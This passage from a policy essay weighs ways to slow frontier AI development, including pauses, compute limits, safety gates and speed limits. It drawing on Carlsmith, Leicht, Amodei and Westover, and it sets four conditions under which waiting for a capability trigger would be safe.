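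The other difficulty is restarting after a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position. This objection is stronger against a complete pause than against a slower pace, because a company that keeps developing has nothing to restart. Carlsmith would avoid a single long pause by requiring proof of safety at each new stage and adjusting the standard if unapproved projects began to catch up.

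### When restraint helps and when it backfires

Carlsmith is most optimistic about regulation within one country. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and an AI agency could likewise approve models without controlling them. Companies could keep competing and would have to show their secrets only to the agency. Rival countries, by contrast, have no neutral agency they all trust.

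A company or country can also slow down alone, without an agreement, either by using up its lead or by dropping out of the race. But a lead may last only months, and a developer that drops out doesn't stop others from building what it feared.

A wider agreement could last longer, though better algorithms would gradually weaken it. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Cotra estimates that the rate at Anthropic is two to three times as fast, which would let the developer with a tenth catch up in only 9 to 13 months. Applying Anthropic's rate to a rogue developer is probably too pessimistic, because one with few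 chips could run fewer experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could restrain AI this way for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

Restraint could backfire if it included trying to stop algorithmic research everywhere, because being confident that no secret project existed would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds extremely frightening in itself. Restraint could also concentrate power if countries merged their AI work into a single project, or if one country used overwhelming military force to impose limits on the rest. Unrestrained development could concentrate power too, so neither course is clearly safer in this respect.

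Democracies could lose their lead if they slowed down and authoritarian states did not. Carlsmith thinks people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. A badly designed slowdown could also make no one safer and provoke a political backlash that would make a better slowdown harder to enact.

These dangers mostly come from long or worldwide restraint. A domestic slowdown of a year or so avoids most of them, though it still risks a backlash and gives up some of the lead. Carlsmith also has a fair reply to people who oppose all restraint. If they accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down, they have no plan for that situation.

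### What each kind of slowdown needs politically

Leicht divides slowdown rules into three kinds. *Input limits* restrict resources such as computing power, *safety gates* require a company to meet a standard before it continues, and *speed limits* allow only a certain amount of progress at a time. Amodei's capability thresholds are safety gates.

Input limits can win political support most easily, because they are simple to measure and people with different aims can agree on them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that the company might move more computing power from research to serving customers. David Sacks, who is sceptical about recursive self-improvement, has also favoured using more computing power for products. Leicht notes that Meta has less to lose than its rivals, since it is generally better at distributing ordinary products than at making breakthroughs. But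 input limits are easy to game, so support might fade once a regulator enforced them strictly.

Safety gates need an agency with the power to refuse permission. Parekh describes Amodei's version as close to a "license to train", because the government could stop a training run without showing that harm was imminent. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the President can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. A strong federal gate therefore probably needs either the President's support or many Republican votes. Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a veto favours light regulation.

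Speed limits need an agreed measure of progress, which may be harder to get than the votes to pass them. They have a political advantage because their supporters don't have to agree on which danger matters most. Someone worried about hackers and someone worried about job losses can both want more time to adapt. A speed limit would also restrain the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement, even if the law doesn't define it.

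Leicht argues that even people who want rapid AI development have reason to support a moderate slowdown. If AI advances too fast for politicians, they might respond with something close to nationalisation. After a serious incident, they could shut down a laboratory or two, ban new models or tell company heads that recursive self-improvement is now illegal. Leicht expects Congress and the executive to become willing to act soon, with or without a deal with China. That forecast is hard to reconcile with Trump's position in September, but a major incident could change that position quickly. Legislators would be less likely to choose a blunt rule if they had a workable one ready.

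Leicht wants to use all three kinds in sequence. This makes the choice between Amodei and Westover less stark, because a government could limit inputs now and rely on a safety gate once that gate worked.

### A test for any trigger

It is safe to wait for a trigger only if four conditions hold:

- **Measurement:** people outside the company can measure both capability and safeguards, and the error is smaller than the margin that remains.
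- **Timing:** the slowdown takes effect before the margin runs out, even if progress is as fast as it plausibly could be.
- **Authority:** someone outside the company can order the slowdown, and disobeying costs the company more than it gains.
- **Rivals:** on the day the trigger fires, the leader is far enough ahead to finish the necessary safety work, or its rivals have agreed to a slowdown that it can verify.

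Failing any one of them makes waiting unsafe. Amodei's capability thresholds do well on one, partly satisfy another and fail two.

Triggers based on a safety margin fail because the margin can't be measured well. Even with evaluators inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how much faster the company is improving its models. Measuring "corresponding improvements" in safety is harder still, because nobody has shown how much monitoring or security a given rise in capability requires.

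Timing depends on whether a company may continue development while the agency decides. If the agency takes 40 days to check and deliberate, a company that may continue until the agency objects gets 40 more days of development, while one that needs approval before starting a training run above the threshold has to wait. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for decisions to block a model, but hasn't settled whether companies would need approval first. Requiring it would largely prevent development during the review, though research on better algorithms could continue between runs.

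The proposal currently fails on authority because no American agency has the power to block training. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already asked in June for a power to block dangerous deployments, with protections against abuse. Neither request has become law. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the power would also need serious penalties behind it, like those that give bank supervisors their influence. On 30 November, OpenAI's heads also called for shared limits, but according to Parekh they did not name an enforcer.

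The proposal partly satisfies the condition about rivals. The American lead is probably long enough for a short slowdown but not for the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires, and it could shrink before the trigger fires.

Westover's plan would also need legal authority, unless companies adopted it voluntarily, and it would use up the same lead. But compliance would be easier to measure, because an auditor can check how old a model is, or estimate how much computing power goes into research, without knowing whether the safeguards work. Companies might mislabel some of that research, but auditors are more likely to catch this than to correctly judge a safety case that nobody yet knows how to write. A lag or a compute cap is therefore the safer rule to start with. Amodei's thresholds could replace it once outsiders can test safeguards reliably and an agency can act on the results.
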